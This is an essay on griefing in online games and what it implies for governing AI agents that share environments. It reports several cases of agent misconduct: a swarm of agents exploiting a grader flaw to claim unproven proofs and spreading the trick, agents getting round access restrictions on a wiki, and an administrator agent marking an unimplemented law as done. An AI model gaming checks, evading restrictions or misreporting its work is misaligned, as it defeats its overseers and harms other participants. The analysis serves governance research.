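# What griefing in virtual worlds teaches about governing AI agents in shared environments

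## Griefing, virtual worlds and the environments AI agents now share

Griefing is deliberately spoiling a shared environment for others, in ways its purpose does not call for. The word comes from the online games of the late 1990s, in which some players enjoyed giving others grief. In a typical case from March 2016, players of the online shooter *Tom Clancy's The Division* found that one character could block another's path. Some stood in the doorway out of the starting area, which won them nothing but kept newcomers from getting into the game.

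Many actions hurt other players but are not griefing. In August 2026 a lone player, AetherWraith, wrecked the home station of a large industrial group in SpaceMolt, a space game whose players are AI programs. The victims spent the next 23 hours arming themselves, at nearly sixteen times their usual rate of spending. The game's developers treated the attack as play (SpaceMolt, *AetherWraith Wrecked a Station. Then the Economy Moved*, 2026). SpaceMolt has guns, pirates and stations that players can build, and losing a station is a risk of owning one.

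Cheating also differs from griefing. A cheat breaks the rules, usually to win, like a player of a shooting game who runs a hidden program that aims the gun. A griefer may be content to lose as long as everyone else has a bad time. The two can overlap, since a player may use a forbidden program purely to torment people. Ordinary rudeness is less serious and passes quickly, such as when someone calls a teammate an idiot after a lost round. It becomes griefing when the same person follows the teammate from match to match to keep insulting them.

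Each of these lines varies from place to place. On most servers of the building game Minecraft, knocking down another player's house is the textbook case of griefing, while the server 2b2t is famous for allowing it. Under SpaceMolt's *Terms of Use* (2026), players may fight, spy and wage faction wars, but they may not harass others "outside of normal gameplay". That rule depends almost entirely on what "normal" means, and a stranger could not work that out from the act alone without knowing what the place is for.

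### How a virtual world works

A virtual world is an online place that many users share at once and that continues when they log off. A server, made up of one or more computers, keeps the authoritative record of the world's state, including where each character is and what it owns. Each user runs a program called a client, which displays that state and sends requests to change it, such as to walk north or sell ten units of ore. The server checks each request against the rules in its code, changes the state if the rules allow it, and sends the result to every user it affects.

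When the client shows something different from the server's state, the server's state counts. In SpaceMolt, a command to jump to another star system sometimes takes effect on the server while the client reports a failure. SpaceMolt's *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand* (2026) reports that some agents in this situation wrote log entries about being trapped in hyperspace, although their ships had jumped.

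Users act through accounts. Each account has a name and a password and controls one or more characters. Any record of good or bad conduct attaches to the account. The server logs which account sent a command, but not who was at the keyboard or whether that person also has other accounts, known as alternate accounts.

The operator is the body that runs the environment and can change its rules and code. It can log every command, move or delete any object, rewrite the physics overnight and permanently ban an account, powers with no real parallel offline. SpaceMolt's developers reserve the right to remove any virtual item at any time, for game balance "or other reasons".

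In practice, operators' limited attention restricts those powers. SpaceMolt has 505 star systems, and its developers admit they do not know what is happening in most of them; they read automated daily digests instead. According to *Dispatches from the Void*, the project's list of posts, no human on the team has read any of the server's roughly 480,000 lines of code. This is an extreme case, but even an operator who has read every line gets only a log of who did what and when, without their reasons.

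### From text worlds to Minecraft

The first virtual worlds were text-based. Two students at the University of Essex wrote MUD (Multi-User Dungeon) in 1978, and many successors followed, including LambdaMOO in 1990. Lucasfilm Games began testing Habitat, an early graphical world for home computers, in 1986. Ultima Online brought virtual worlds to a mass audience in 1997. EVE Online and Second Life both date from 2003. Theft and betrayal between players are part of the game in EVE Online, while Second Life has no set goal and its residents build most of what is in it. Minecraft appeared in 2009. Anyone with a spare computer could become an operator, so the game came to have a great many operators, each with their own rules. The worlds whose players are AI agents are less than a year old.

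### What an AI agent is, and whom it acts for

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps with little supervision. The model itself usually only turns one text into another. Software around it supplies a description of the situation and a list of available tools, the model responds with an action, and the software carries out the action and puts the result into the next description. This loop may repeat thousands of times. The model can work only with what fits into that description, known as its context window, so an agent remembers what happened the day before only if it or someone else wrote it down.

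An agent's deployer is the person or firm that sends it into the environment and on whose behalf it acts. (SpaceMolt's developers, confusingly, call deployers "operators".) In a conventional online game, any dispute over conduct has two parties, the company and the player. With agents there are at least three, because the player's role is split between the agent that acts and the deployer that wanted something done.

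A shared environment is any system in which agents with different owners, or agents and people, act on the same state. Besides games, this includes forums and document folders that several firms' agents can edit.

### The agent environments of 2026

The best known is Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened at the start of 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, much as people do on the discussion site Reddit, while their human creators "sit on the sidelines and watch", according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). A user typically sets up an agent with OpenClaw, a program that runs on the user's computer and can access its files and messaging apps, and then tells the agent to join. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced in March that it was buying the site. Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring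 Moltbook* (2026) covers the deal and early doubts about how authentic the posts were.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook. They found many of the statistical patterns of human forums, such as a small minority producing much of the activity. It is hard to tell how much of this the agents did of their own accord. In its first weeks the site had no real way to stop people from posing as agents, according to PC Gamer's *This space MMO was coded by AI, is played by AI*. Genuine agents may also post only what their users tell them to, and Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, point out that the public traces are not enough to distinguish an agent's own decisions from a user's prompting. It therefore seems safest to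 treat the 185,000 as a count of accounts.

SpaceMolt is closer to the older virtual worlds. It is a persistent game, played entirely through text and data, that went live on January 31, 2026, according to SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026). Agents connect over a standard interface for linking AI models to outside software, and each may take one action every ten seconds, around the clock. They mine, trade, fight and form factions across five empires. SpaceMolt's site describes humans as "observers and coaches". Drones patrol the core systems of each empire to protect players from what SpaceMolt's guide to the game calls "griefing", and the patrols thin out towards a mostly lawless frontier.

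SpaceMolt's *Month Two* (2026) reports that by mid-April the game had over 4,700 registered players, with 1,100 to 1,400 typically connected at once. Far fewer people are behind those accounts. One deployer, Brocktree, runs about 200 agents, roughly 160 miners and 40 haulers, and says in SpaceMolt's *Operator Spotlight* (2026) that "everything is decided by me". Scripts do much of the routine work. By contrast, one of the developers has let a single session of an AI model run a fleet of 154 ships without human control. An account in SpaceMolt may therefore represent an independent agent, part of a much larger one, or little more than a script. Lee and colleagues regard trading algorithms on financial exchanges as a society of the firms that wrote them, not of the programs. Brocktree's swarm likewise seems to represent its deployer rather than a society of 200 agents.

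Most of what is known about SpaceMolt comes from its developers. They generated their long posts of March and April with Anthropic's Claude, using game data, daily summaries and chat logs, and they acknowledge at the end of both that they cannot verify every anecdote. Their July and August posts have no such note. The head counts come straight from the game's data and are probably sound. The stories about particular agents deserve more caution, because in the March and April posts one model was summarising logs that other models had largely written.

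The AI Village is smaller, and outsiders can see much more of its activity. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI can do, started it with four agents running for two hours a day. It now has 27 running for eight hours a day, according to *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* by Christine Kozobarich, who has followed the project as an outside observer. Each agent has its own virtual computer, and all of them share a group chat, email and online documents. They work for one to three weeks at a time on a goal such as opening a merchandise store or raising money for charity. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file grows too long, the agent condenses it. The next session starts from the condensed version, which tends to preserve conclusions better than the doubts that came with them.

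AI agents also share environments at work. Kozobarich describes the industry's attention moving from single agents to teams whose members delegate to one another and review one another's output. Such teams need shared files and some kind of message board. Few firms let outsiders watch, but an experiment in Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) used a similar arrangement for a different kind of work. The start-up investor and a partner company put 50 agents into one Minecraft world for three hours and told them to "build a thriving civilization". The agents had a directory of one another, direct messages and a shared file space. They sent about 5,900 messages, and the agent at the top of the directory became the de facto leader and wrote the colony's plan into the shared files.

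In the Minecraft colony and the AI Village, unlike in SpaceMolt and Moltbook, the same people run the environment and send in the agents. This is presumably also true of many teams of agents inside companies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes failures of coordination between agents with the same goal from conflict between agents with different goals. A team with one owner is mostly exposed to coordination failures. When agents have different owners, they can come into conflict even if each does exactly what its own deployer wants, because the deployers may want incompatible things. Game operators' experience is much closer to this second case.

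It may also become the usual situation. In October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which makes the AI agent Muse, said the company wants "billions of Muses in a network" working together for people and businesses. Yildirim (2026) adds in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* that it is unclear what the collaboration will involve. Whoever runs such a network will need rules, penalties and some way to undo damage, all of which online games have been trying out for about forty years.

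But they tried them out on people. A player was one person, who had to sleep, remembered last week's ban and played for fun. Software is easy to duplicate, as Hammond and colleagues note. In SpaceMolt, when the deployer of a swarm of over 100 accounts quit, the volume of events in the whole game fell by 56% overnight. Agents there can play without a break. Many begin each session with no memory of the last, and one, GentleCorsair, has introduced itself to the same community about a dozen times in nearly the same way. Under the game's terms, the deployer is responsible for what the agent does, though the deployer may have been asleep when it happened. Which lessons from griefing still apply when the participant can be copied, runs day and night, may forget its past and acts for someone else?

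## Finding out why the harm happens

A punishment that stops one griefer can please another. In Taiwan in the early 2000s, angry players of online games posted offenders' names on public forums, but one griefer wrote on a bulletin board that he felt honoured to be wanted by six clans. Lin and Sun (2005), in *The 'White-eyed' Player Culture*, found this attitude among players who griefed openly. The same publicity might well have embarrassed someone who had only been careless.

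The Integrity Institute's *Harm motivations*, a guide to online abuse, argues that defences should match what the abuser wants. People who want money will study a platform's defences and spend time trying to beat them, while people with a personal motive usually have less technical skill. A slightly higher technical barrier may therefore stop most people with a grudge but only delay a fraudster.

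When an AI agent causes harm, the reason may lie outside the account that did the damage. If a deployer has told 200 agents to block a trade route, banning one leaves 199 still blocking it. If the cause is a bug, a ban punishes a deployer who didn't know about it and would have fixed it if asked.

### Four kinds of grief play

Many researchers use a classification from Foo and Koivisto's *Defining grief play in MMORPGs* (2004). An MMORPG, or massively multiplayer online role-playing game, is a virtual world in which players develop characters by fighting and completing tasks. The classification has four categories:

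- Harassment is behaviour that upsets the people around the griefer, such as a stream of insults.
- Power imposition is the use of superior strength against a weaker character. Jackson, who interviewed ten players about bad behaviour, gives the example of a high-level character who keeps killing low-level ones so that they cannot advance.
- Scamming is cheating people out of goods or money.
- Greed play is acting only for oneself, with no regard for anyone else's enjoyment.

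Rubin and Camm's *Deception in video games* (2013) adds casual griefing, in which players refuse to follow the rules purely for entertainment.

Foo and Koivisto define grief play as disruptive and "usually" intentional. Greed play is the exception, in which the actor is the only one to benefit but does not specifically mean to disrupt anyone. To make this distinction, someone has to know what the actor intended, but the victim sees only the act and its effects.

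Richard Bartle, one of the two students who wrote MUD, made this point in a 2005 post to MUD-Dev, a mailing list for designers of virtual worlds. Another member had suggested that players who chase levels and players who cause grief might share a motive. Bartle replied that a player bent on gaining levels may trample on others and be shocked to learn that those players call it griefing. The player may be selfish and unthinking, but the aim is to gain levels. He thought that many victims are "griefed" by people who do not realise they are causing grief, and that designers who know this can build better games.

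Lin and Sun's 53 interviews with Taiwanese players support Bartle. Only four interviewees called themselves griefers. Others griefed occasionally but didn't think of it as griefing, and they blamed griefing on people unlike themselves, typically younger ones. Some condemned other players for using bots, programs that play on a person's behalf, but used them too. A complaint is therefore decent evidence that someone suffered, but it isn't a reliable guide to the cause.

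### What griefers get out of it

According to the game designer's blog Zen of Design (2011), griefers enjoy killing the same player 20 times in a row because the victim cannot stop it. Yee, in *Faces of Grief*, writes that they get a similar pleasure from scams and theft, which give them control over an unwilling victim's possessions.

Griefers have motives other than power. In *A taxonomy of griefer type by motivation* (2017), Achterbosch, Miller and Vamplew surveyed 1,188 MMORPG players, interviewed 15, and sorted griefers into eight types by motive. They describe some of these types as new to the research, including the elitist and the retaliator, who griefs to get back at someone. Achterbosch's *PhD survey participants requested for study about griefing in MMORPGs* (2012) was one of many invitations posted on game forums, and people with strong feelings about griefing were probably the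 most likely to answer. So although the researchers call the population they sampled representative, their survey is better evidence that motives vary than of how common each one is.

The same three researchers' *Participant Observation of Griefing in a Journey Through World of Warcraft* gives examples of some of these motives. World of Warcraft is a fantasy MMORPG in which two factions, the Horde and the Alliance, are at war. Achterbosch played a Horde character for just over 490 hours, mostly in 2013 but also in 2014 and 2016, without telling the other players that he was studying them.

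Three or four Alliance players killed a far weaker player at a portal that lower-level characters had to pass through, then waited by his corpse and killed him again. In another incident, a player who had lost a ring to a teammate lured several groups of monsters onto the whole team and left. Boredom seemed to matter too, since nobody sabotaged the 25-player battles when they were new, but sabotage became more common as they aged.

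Achterbosch also became a retaliator. An Alliance player was attacking weaker characters in a town and escaping the guards by slipping into a private area where no one could follow. Achterbosch and others hid, ambushed the attacker and drove him off. He admits that it was "kind of fun". This may be the only motive in the study that he knew first-hand. The pleasure of the players at the portal, according to the paper, "had to be assumed".

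Players are fairly tolerant of greed play. In Achterbosch's survey, only 14.6% said that monopolising the monsters other people need is griefing, 35.7% said it is not, and the rest said it sometimes is. By comparison, over 90% said verbal abuse is griefing. In 2016, the game's developers let players share the credit for a kill, which removed most of the reason to compete for monsters. Soon afterwards, a stranger followed Achterbosch around, struck each animal once to share the credit, and then refused to collect the loot, so Achterbosch could not take the skins. The stranger was not on the quest that called for the animals, and taunted him about it. The new rule had worked against greed, but it did not prevent spite and gave spiteful players another way to harass people.

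### Why an agent might do damage

There are at least five reasons an AI agent might spoil an environment for others, and each would probably leave different traces in an operator's logs. There is little research on those traces yet, so the signs below are reasoned guesses.

If the deployer ordered the harm, the logs would show accounts that pick out particular victims, change tactics when someone blocks them, and resume the same campaign after a restart. Several accounts may also act together, but coordination alone proves only that they are under common control. In spring 2026, fifteen SpaceMolt agents named after gods, all from one deployer, began trading with each other and docking in synchronised patterns. The developers could not tell whether this was a trading strategy, a test or an expression of someone's interest in mythology.

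When the deployer is responsible, the penalty must apply to the deployer and all of its accounts, since a replacement agent costs almost nothing. But the agent may have been following a stranger's instructions. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers interacted with live agents, some of which obeyed people who were not their owners. An operator should find out who gave the instruction before punishing the owner.

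**The goal rewards it.** Nobody asked for harm, but the harmful act helps the agent reach the goal it was given. An operator would repeatedly see the agent gain from the act, and agents from unrelated deployers might discover the same behaviour. The remedy is to remove the gain, though the agents may then look for another one. SpaceMolt's Kurarin fleet, for example, switched to farming combat experience after a patch ended its mass self-destructions.

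Sometimes the reward lies outside the environment. Clark reports in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki in mid-2026. Their task was to look things up on the web, and they were not supposed to be able to write to it. They found a way to do so, and used the wiki to ask each other for answers and share tricks for getting round their restrictions. Whoever ran the wiki could easily have mistaken this for vandalism, but changing the wiki's rules would not have changed the agents' task. Activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company stepped in.

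**The agent copied its peers.** The operator can recognize copying by the order in which accounts join in. One account starts, and the next to join are those that read its posts or received its messages. Banning the latest imitator achieves little while the original example is still visible, so the operator needs to remove it and warn those who have already seen it. There may also be no single culprit. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues studied agents that compete for shared resources or hand work to one another, and found failures that cannot be reduced to any individual agent.

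**The automation is broken.** A faulty script repeats the same action at regular intervals, with no benefit to anyone, and doesn't change when others respond. The operator should pause the account and tell the deployer, but shouldn't record a violation against anyone.

Around the time the gods appeared, a group of SpaceMolt accounts with names running from myCrystalMiner1 to myTransport6 began repeatedly destroying their own ships in a single star system, returning to life each time. They died 634 times in one day, and the game's daily death count rose sixfold. The deaths stopped as suddenly as they had started. The developers suspected an attempt to profit from the rules for returning to life, a test of some kind, or broken automation, but they never found out which.

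The numbered names and mindless repetition most naturally suggest a broken script. But an operator who saw only the death count could reasonably have suspected an attempt to overload the server, and the Kurarin fleet had mass self-destructed just a month earlier. The quickest way to check would have been to pause the accounts and ask their deployer, who would probably have been grateful if the behavior was accidental, though a malicious deployer might have lied.

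**The model was badly trained.** The same misconduct would appear in agents that have different deployers and tasks and share only the underlying model. For instance, agents whose training included a narrow set of bad examples have gone on to file false reports. The operator and the deployer usually can't retrain the model, but the operator can restrict what agents built on it may do and report the problem to the model's developer. To do either, the operator needs to know which model each agent runs on, which an ordinary account record does not include.

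These causes can overlap. An agent may find a trick because its goal rewards it, and a hundred others may then copy the trick.

### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

That is roughly what happened in a case study that Google DeepMind published in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how a swarm of agents collaborates and had not planned to test for cheating. They gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The problems ranged from simple ones to open conjectures. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though each had its own mathematical persona.

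The agents could post on a public board, send each other direct messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof the automatic grader accepted. Every agent's instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt to bypass verification and give it no credit, but only the grader enforced this warning.

The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had properly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck and found a flaw in the grader that let it collect credit for a problem without proving it. It recorded the discovery in its memory as a breakthrough worth keeping for future runs. Its fake proofs went into the library like any others, and agents looking there for good technique studied them and worked out the trick. Direct messages later spread it too. Within 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

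In Clark's breakdown, 9% of the agents were exploiters, who ignored the ban and used the flaw. Another 5% were converts, who hesitated or refused at first and then cheated. Whistleblowers made up 24%; they refused to cheat and tried to stop the cheating. The other 62% never noticed the flaw and kept working on honest proofs until there were no problems left. The 14% in The Next Web's headline therefore understates how tempting the flaw was, because most of the agents didn't know about it. Of the 38 agents that did, 14 used it, which is more than a third.

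The agents that turned to cheating explained why. Some had watched fake proofs pass the grader and enter the library without consequence, and one concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Others were reacting to the contest's rules. Each problem locked permanently to whoever submitted first, so an honest agent could spend a lot of computing on a proof and lose the problem to a fake that took a fraction of the effort. After losing several problems this way, some stopped trying to compete fairly, and one wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

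A bad model cannot be the whole explanation, since the whistleblowers ran on the same model under the same ban. Judging by the converts' notes, much of the difference came from what they had seen other agents get away with and what they were losing by staying honest. Although The Next Web reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs, the case is still narrow, because agents built on another model might divide quite differently.

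Among the whistleblowers, Prover-beta audited the library, told three peers they had been swindled, demanded disqualifications and stopped proving theorems in protest. Prover-rho confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others asked the organisers to strip the cheaters of credit and reopen the problems. A few of the agents that had taken up cheating also proposed repairs to the system while they were exploiting it.

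None of this stopped the cheating. The complaints went to a feedback channel that the researchers read only after the run. The agents could not dispute a claimed solution, remove a fake from the library or penalise a cheat. If anything, Prover-beta's boycott just left one fewer honest competitor.

The researchers argue that fixing the grader would only start a contest of patches and new exploits, in which the exploiters are faster and more persistent. They recommend graduated sanctions and a way to settle disputes. They also want to keep communication channels open, because the channels that spread the exploit also let other agents discover the fraud. The converts' reasons suggest some simpler measures too. Someone could have read the complaints as they came in and returned problems won with a fake proof to the pool.

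### Whether an agent can grief without spite

The DeepMind case lends some support to the argument that agents cannot grief at all because griefing takes spite and software has none. The exploiters were after credit, and the wasted work of 62 honest agents seems to have been a side effect. In Foo and Koivisto's terms that is greed play, and so are the posts on the German wiki. For an honest agent whose problem was taken, the practical harm was the same whether or not the cheat intended it.

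But the argument goes too far. If a spiteful person deploys an agent that feels nothing to harm others, that is still griefing in the full sense. A badly trained model may also do harm that serves no goal anyone gave it. And an agent does not need feelings to retaliate. Prover-beta declared itself "appalled" and did go on strike, whether or not it felt anything. An agent trained on human writing may have learned from it how wronged people talk and how they take revenge.

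The absence of spite matters more when choosing a remedy. Players have long been told to ignore griefers, which makes sense if the griefer wants a reaction. At a city gate in World of Warcraft, Achterbosch watched an Alliance player kill duellists who had just finished a friendly fight and then gloat to everyone nearby. The player would have had much less reason to do this without a crowd. The myCrystalMiner accounts, however, would presumably have kept blowing themselves up even on an empty server. New content seemed to help with the bored saboteurs, but it wouldn't help with these accounts because they were run by a script, which can't get bored.

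Shame is just as unreliable. In *Players who play to make others cry*, a survey of 200 university students, those who enjoyed being anonymous online also reported enjoying every category of grief play motive in the study. Removing anonymity might restrain such people, but it can restrain an agent only through its deployer.

Agents without spite should be easier to manage than people in one respect. The stranger who spoiled Achterbosch's hunt gained nothing from it, so there was no reward to take away. An agent that does damage for credit, by contrast, has no reason to continue once the credit is gone, although it may well look for another flaw. But if a deployer sent the agent for fun, the deployer may enjoy it only while watching, and the agent could carry on for days after the deployer has lost interest.

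## Writing the rules and deciding who makes them

An operator's log records acts but not the reasons for them, so rules work better when they address acts rather than motives. The operator still has to choose which acts to forbid, how precisely to describe them, and who makes these decisions.

### What to forbid

SpaceMolt's terms forbid surprisingly little. Besides harassment "outside of normal gameplay", they prohibit attacking or overloading the server, exploiting bugs instead of reporting them, breaking the law, posing as the developers, and trying to get into other players' accounts. Most of these rules protect the server and its accounts, and griefing falls almost entirely under the harassment clause.

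A short list suits a game about pirates, but in a document folder that several firms share, destroying a rival's work would be the first thing to ban. The operator can start from what the place is for and forbid acts that stop others from using it that way. The player blocking the doorway in *The Division* would break such a rule, but AetherWraith would not.

SpaceMolt holds agents to the same standards as human players, which assumes that agents understand the rules as people do. The harassment clause makes sense only to someone who can tell the game from what happens outside it. According to SpaceMolt's developers, agents treat even placeholder text as part of the game's world. When the developers adjust the combat formulas, a religious faction called the Cult of the Signal works the change into its theology. Agents that interpret software updates this way may also fail to notice when a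 feud is no longer part of the game.

### How players get round a rule

Both griefers and the losing side of a fight can interpret a vague rule in their own favor. A SpaceMolt fleet could destroy the same newcomer's ship twenty times and call it faction warfare, and the owners of the station that AetherWraith wrecked could have called that attack harassment. The operator has even more room for interpretation. SpaceMolt's developers may remove anyone for conduct they believe is "otherwise objectionable", so an agent cannot know beforehand whether they will object to its next move.

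A list of banned acts is easier to obey, but it encourages people to do the nearest thing that isn't on it. SpaceMolt's ban on impersonation covers only the developers and "other official entities", so players may apparently pose as one another. The developers made the game's computer-run pirates send fake distress calls in the names of real players seen nearby, and an agent that copied them would probably break no rule. In World of Warcraft, a stranger spoiled a hunt by refusing to pick up loot, which nobody would have thought to ban.

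### Turning "do not disrupt others" into a rule

Suppose that agents from several firms edit a shared folder, and the operator's only rule is "do not disrupt others". One agent is about to replace a paragraph that another firm's agent wrote this morning. The new version may be better, and the other firm may be furious. The rule gives the agent no way to tell whether it should go ahead. The operator could try this instead:

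> An agent may not delete or replace text that another deployer's agent added in the past 24 hours, unless that deployer or its agent has agreed in the document's comments. A deployer's agents may together make at most 30 changes per hour to a document.

Before acting, the agent checks the document's history to see who wrote the paragraph and when. It searches the comments for an agreement and counts the changes that its deployer's agents have made in the past hour. If the paragraph is three hours old and nobody has agreed, the agent posts its version as a suggestion. Afterwards the operator can run the same checks on the log and should get the same answers, without guessing what anyone intended. These figures are invented, and a real operator would base them on what honest agents normally do.

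A hostile deployer would read the rule just as carefully. It could wait 24 hours and one minute and then delete everything. It could also leave the paragraph alone and bury it under 30 pages of nonsense, or use accounts that the operator doesn't know belong to the deployer. The operator can protect text until its author marks it as finished, and can limit the number of words added as well as the number of changes, but someone will then find another gap.

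The vague rule therefore seems worth keeping as a backstop, with weaker consequences. The operator could pause or reverse anything that keeps others from using the folder, but punish only what the precise rule already forbade. An honest agent that misjudged the situation would lose only its edit, though a hostile one could use each new trick without penalty until the operator noticed and banned it.

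The operator also has to put the rule where the agent will see it. Terms that the deployer accepted earlier are of little use to an agent that remembers nothing from past sessions. The description of the editing tool is a better place, because the agent reads it whenever it decides whether to edit.

### LambdaMOO

LambdaMOO, an early text-based virtual world that ran on a Xerox research computer, tried several ways of deciding who makes the rules. Its residents could program new objects, but only its administrators, known as wizards, could use the "toad" command, which erased a character and its account.

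The wizards had spent years settling residents' quarrels, which had produced little except exhaustion and resentment. In late 1992 the chief wizard, Pavel Curtis, announced in a notice titled "LambdaMOO Takes a New Direction" that the wizards would now act only as technicians. They would make no decisions about social life and would carry out whatever the community as a whole decided. But the residents had no procedure for making decisions together, and they put off creating one.

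Four months later, on a Monday night in March 1993, a character named Mr. Bungle entered the crowded living room with a "voodoo doll", a small program that made other characters appear to do things their users had not typed. Julian Dibbell, a journalist and resident, reconstructed the attack in *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993). Mr. Bungle used the doll to describe two characters, legba and Starsinger, performing violent sexual acts, which their players had to read on their screens. Someone threw him out of the room, but the doll worked at a distance, and he carried on until an old-timer called Zippy shut him in a cage that blocked it. The woman who played legba later told Dibbell she had cried while writing about the attack the following evening.

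On the second evening after the attack, legba asked for Mr. Bungle to be toaded. Within a day, as many as 50 players had agreed and about a dozen had objected. But LambdaMOO had more than 1,000 residents, and nobody had settled how many of them it took to speak for the community.

There was also no rule against what Mr. Bungle had done. 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO* reproduces the opening text, which only advises visitors to be careful about the company they keep, as they would in any international city. Some residents concluded that the wizards could not legitimately delete him, and called for laws, elected officials and perhaps prisons. Others wanted the wizards to take charge again. A third group thought such people were as inevitable as noise on a phone line, and preferred to give everyone software to block them.

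The residents never reached a decision. According to Fandom's wiki article *A Rape in Cyberspace*, a wizard then toaded Mr. Bungle on his own initiative. The man behind the character later returned under a new name.

The deletion caused another argument, over whether a wizard could act as judge and jury. Amy Bruckman, who ran a similar world at MIT, described what came next in a talk printed in MIT's *Virtue and Virtuality* (1996). Curtis introduced direct democracy. Any resident could start a petition, and with enough signatures it became a ballot. If two-thirds voted in favour, it became law. One ballot set up a system of arbitration for disputes between residents, and a separately elected board decided who could have more storage space and what could go in public areas. (Bruckman dates the wizards' withdrawal from social decisions to after the deletion. Dibbell, who was writing within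 months of the events, puts it before the attack and is probably right.)

Residents now had courts but still disagreed about the law. According to L'Atelier BNP Paribas' *Crime, punishment, and cyberspace*, the arbitration system mostly exposed a lack of formal definitions, including one for sexual violence. Residents tried many times to define virtual rape, which meant deciding when typed words count as an act. By early 1996, many residents wanted the law to be more formal, while others wanted it loosened or abolished.

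Ballots often reversed earlier ones, and Bruckman thought the whole system worked badly. As an example, she randomly picked one of the last thousand messages on the political mailing list. Its author defended having called another resident a "fascist bitch" and gave some wizards 24 hours to return a program or face formal disputes. One message is weak evidence, although Bruckman insisted that it was typical. Her stronger argument is that a few people posted at such length that answering them would have taken all day, so sensible residents left politics to people with time to spare.

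In 1996 the wizards took back the power to make policy. They called the ideal of making only technical decisions "untenable" and announced that they would no longer avoid actions with social consequences. They wrote that in three and a half years nobody had found a way to stop disruptive players from making the wizards' working environment intolerably hostile.

The LambdaMOO wizards' policy of leaving social decisions to the residents was probably untenable from the start. Only a wizard could delete Mr. Bungle, so a wizard who waited for the community to decide was in effect letting him stay. Residents could later pass laws, but they still needed wizards to carry them out, and anyone who disliked the result could blame the wizards. An operator that alone can remove participants will have to make social decisions, and it would do better to announce in advance when it will remove someone.

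LambdaMOO's residents passed laws and set up a court, so the wizards' complaint does not prove that users cannot govern themselves. But the residents failed to protect the few people who kept the server running, and those people could end the experiment whenever they liked.

### Elected councils

Bruckman hoped that representatives would do better than direct votes. Her world, MediaMOO, had about 1,000 members, all media researchers using their real names. In November 1993 they elected a council. The voting software updated its results every hour, so members could remove a councillor almost immediately.

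Bruckman let the council work out its powers and how to make decisions, which she later called "a horrible mistake". One councillor insisted on consensus, and the others would have needed consensus to choose another method. One of the council's first cases was a harassment complaint from one of its members, who only partly withdrew from the discussion. Another councillor, Michael Day, had a full-time job and tried to answer each objection once, briefly. He felt bullied into submission by opponents with more time to write. Bruckman never fully gave up control, and even her casual opinions carried too much weight. The experiment ended in September 1994, but a committee that advised her on whom to admit continued after that.

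EVE Online's Council of Stellar Management is closer to that committee. Players elect its members, who advise the game's developer, CCP Games, but the company makes and carries out the decisions. Players therefore know who is responsible for a bad rule, which was never clear on LambdaMOO. But they cannot overrule the company, and the council has only as much influence as the company chooses to give it.

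An advisory council looks like the safer model for agents if it represents deployers. If every account had a vote, Brocktree's 200 agents would outvote 199 people with one agent each. Giving each faction a vote would be no better, because the SpaceMolt player Sabaking created seven factions in one day. Day's problem would also get much worse, since an agent can write objections around the clock. A council would need to limit the length of submissions and set an end date for discussion.

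### Ten agents, five worlds

In spring 2026, the start-up Emergence AI ran an experiment in which agents had both rules and votes. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents, that ran for up to 15 days. The towns had the same layout, roles and tools. Four towns each used a different AI model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents died if they ran out of energy. To recharge, they needed credits, which they could earn by persuading the others to vote them a grant.

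Any agent could propose a law at the town hall, and it passed with 70% support. An AI administrator that the residents could not see then carried it out, and never acted on its own initiative. Curtis had wanted his wizards to play roughly this role. But in the mixed town, the administrator marked as implemented a proposal to create a new resident called Lux, and Lux never appeared.

According to the paper, every town had the same bans on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The agents were supposed to learn of these bans from the town's constitution, notes in each agent's instructions, and the descriptions of the tools. The table gives the results. Its crime totals come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own account, and some of its voting figures come from Gizmodo. "Crimes" are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson.

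| Model | Crimes | Alive at the end | Proposals and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 58 proposals; 98% of 332 votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 | 55–85% of votes in favour |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 of 10 | 59 proposals; 37% rejected |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | None, after about 4 days | 10 proposals; 80% passed |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | None, within 7 days | 2 proposals; no votes |

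The GPT-5-mini agents obeyed the law but died because they neglected to recharge. In the mixed town, the crime count levelled off around when seven of the ten agents died, so the levelling off isn't good evidence that the survivors showed restraint. The town's crime total is also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to only 237.

Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, describes the Claude town as the most socially stable. Its agents passed twelve measures within the first day and eventually added 32 articles to their constitution. The researchers regard the 98% approval rate as rubber-stamping. The voting procedure may partly explain that rate, since a proposal passed automatically once its author and six others supported it, and opponents who had not yet voted may have lost their chance. Proposals received just under six votes on average.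 The voters also all ran on the same model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of a good law than agreement among ten different people would be.

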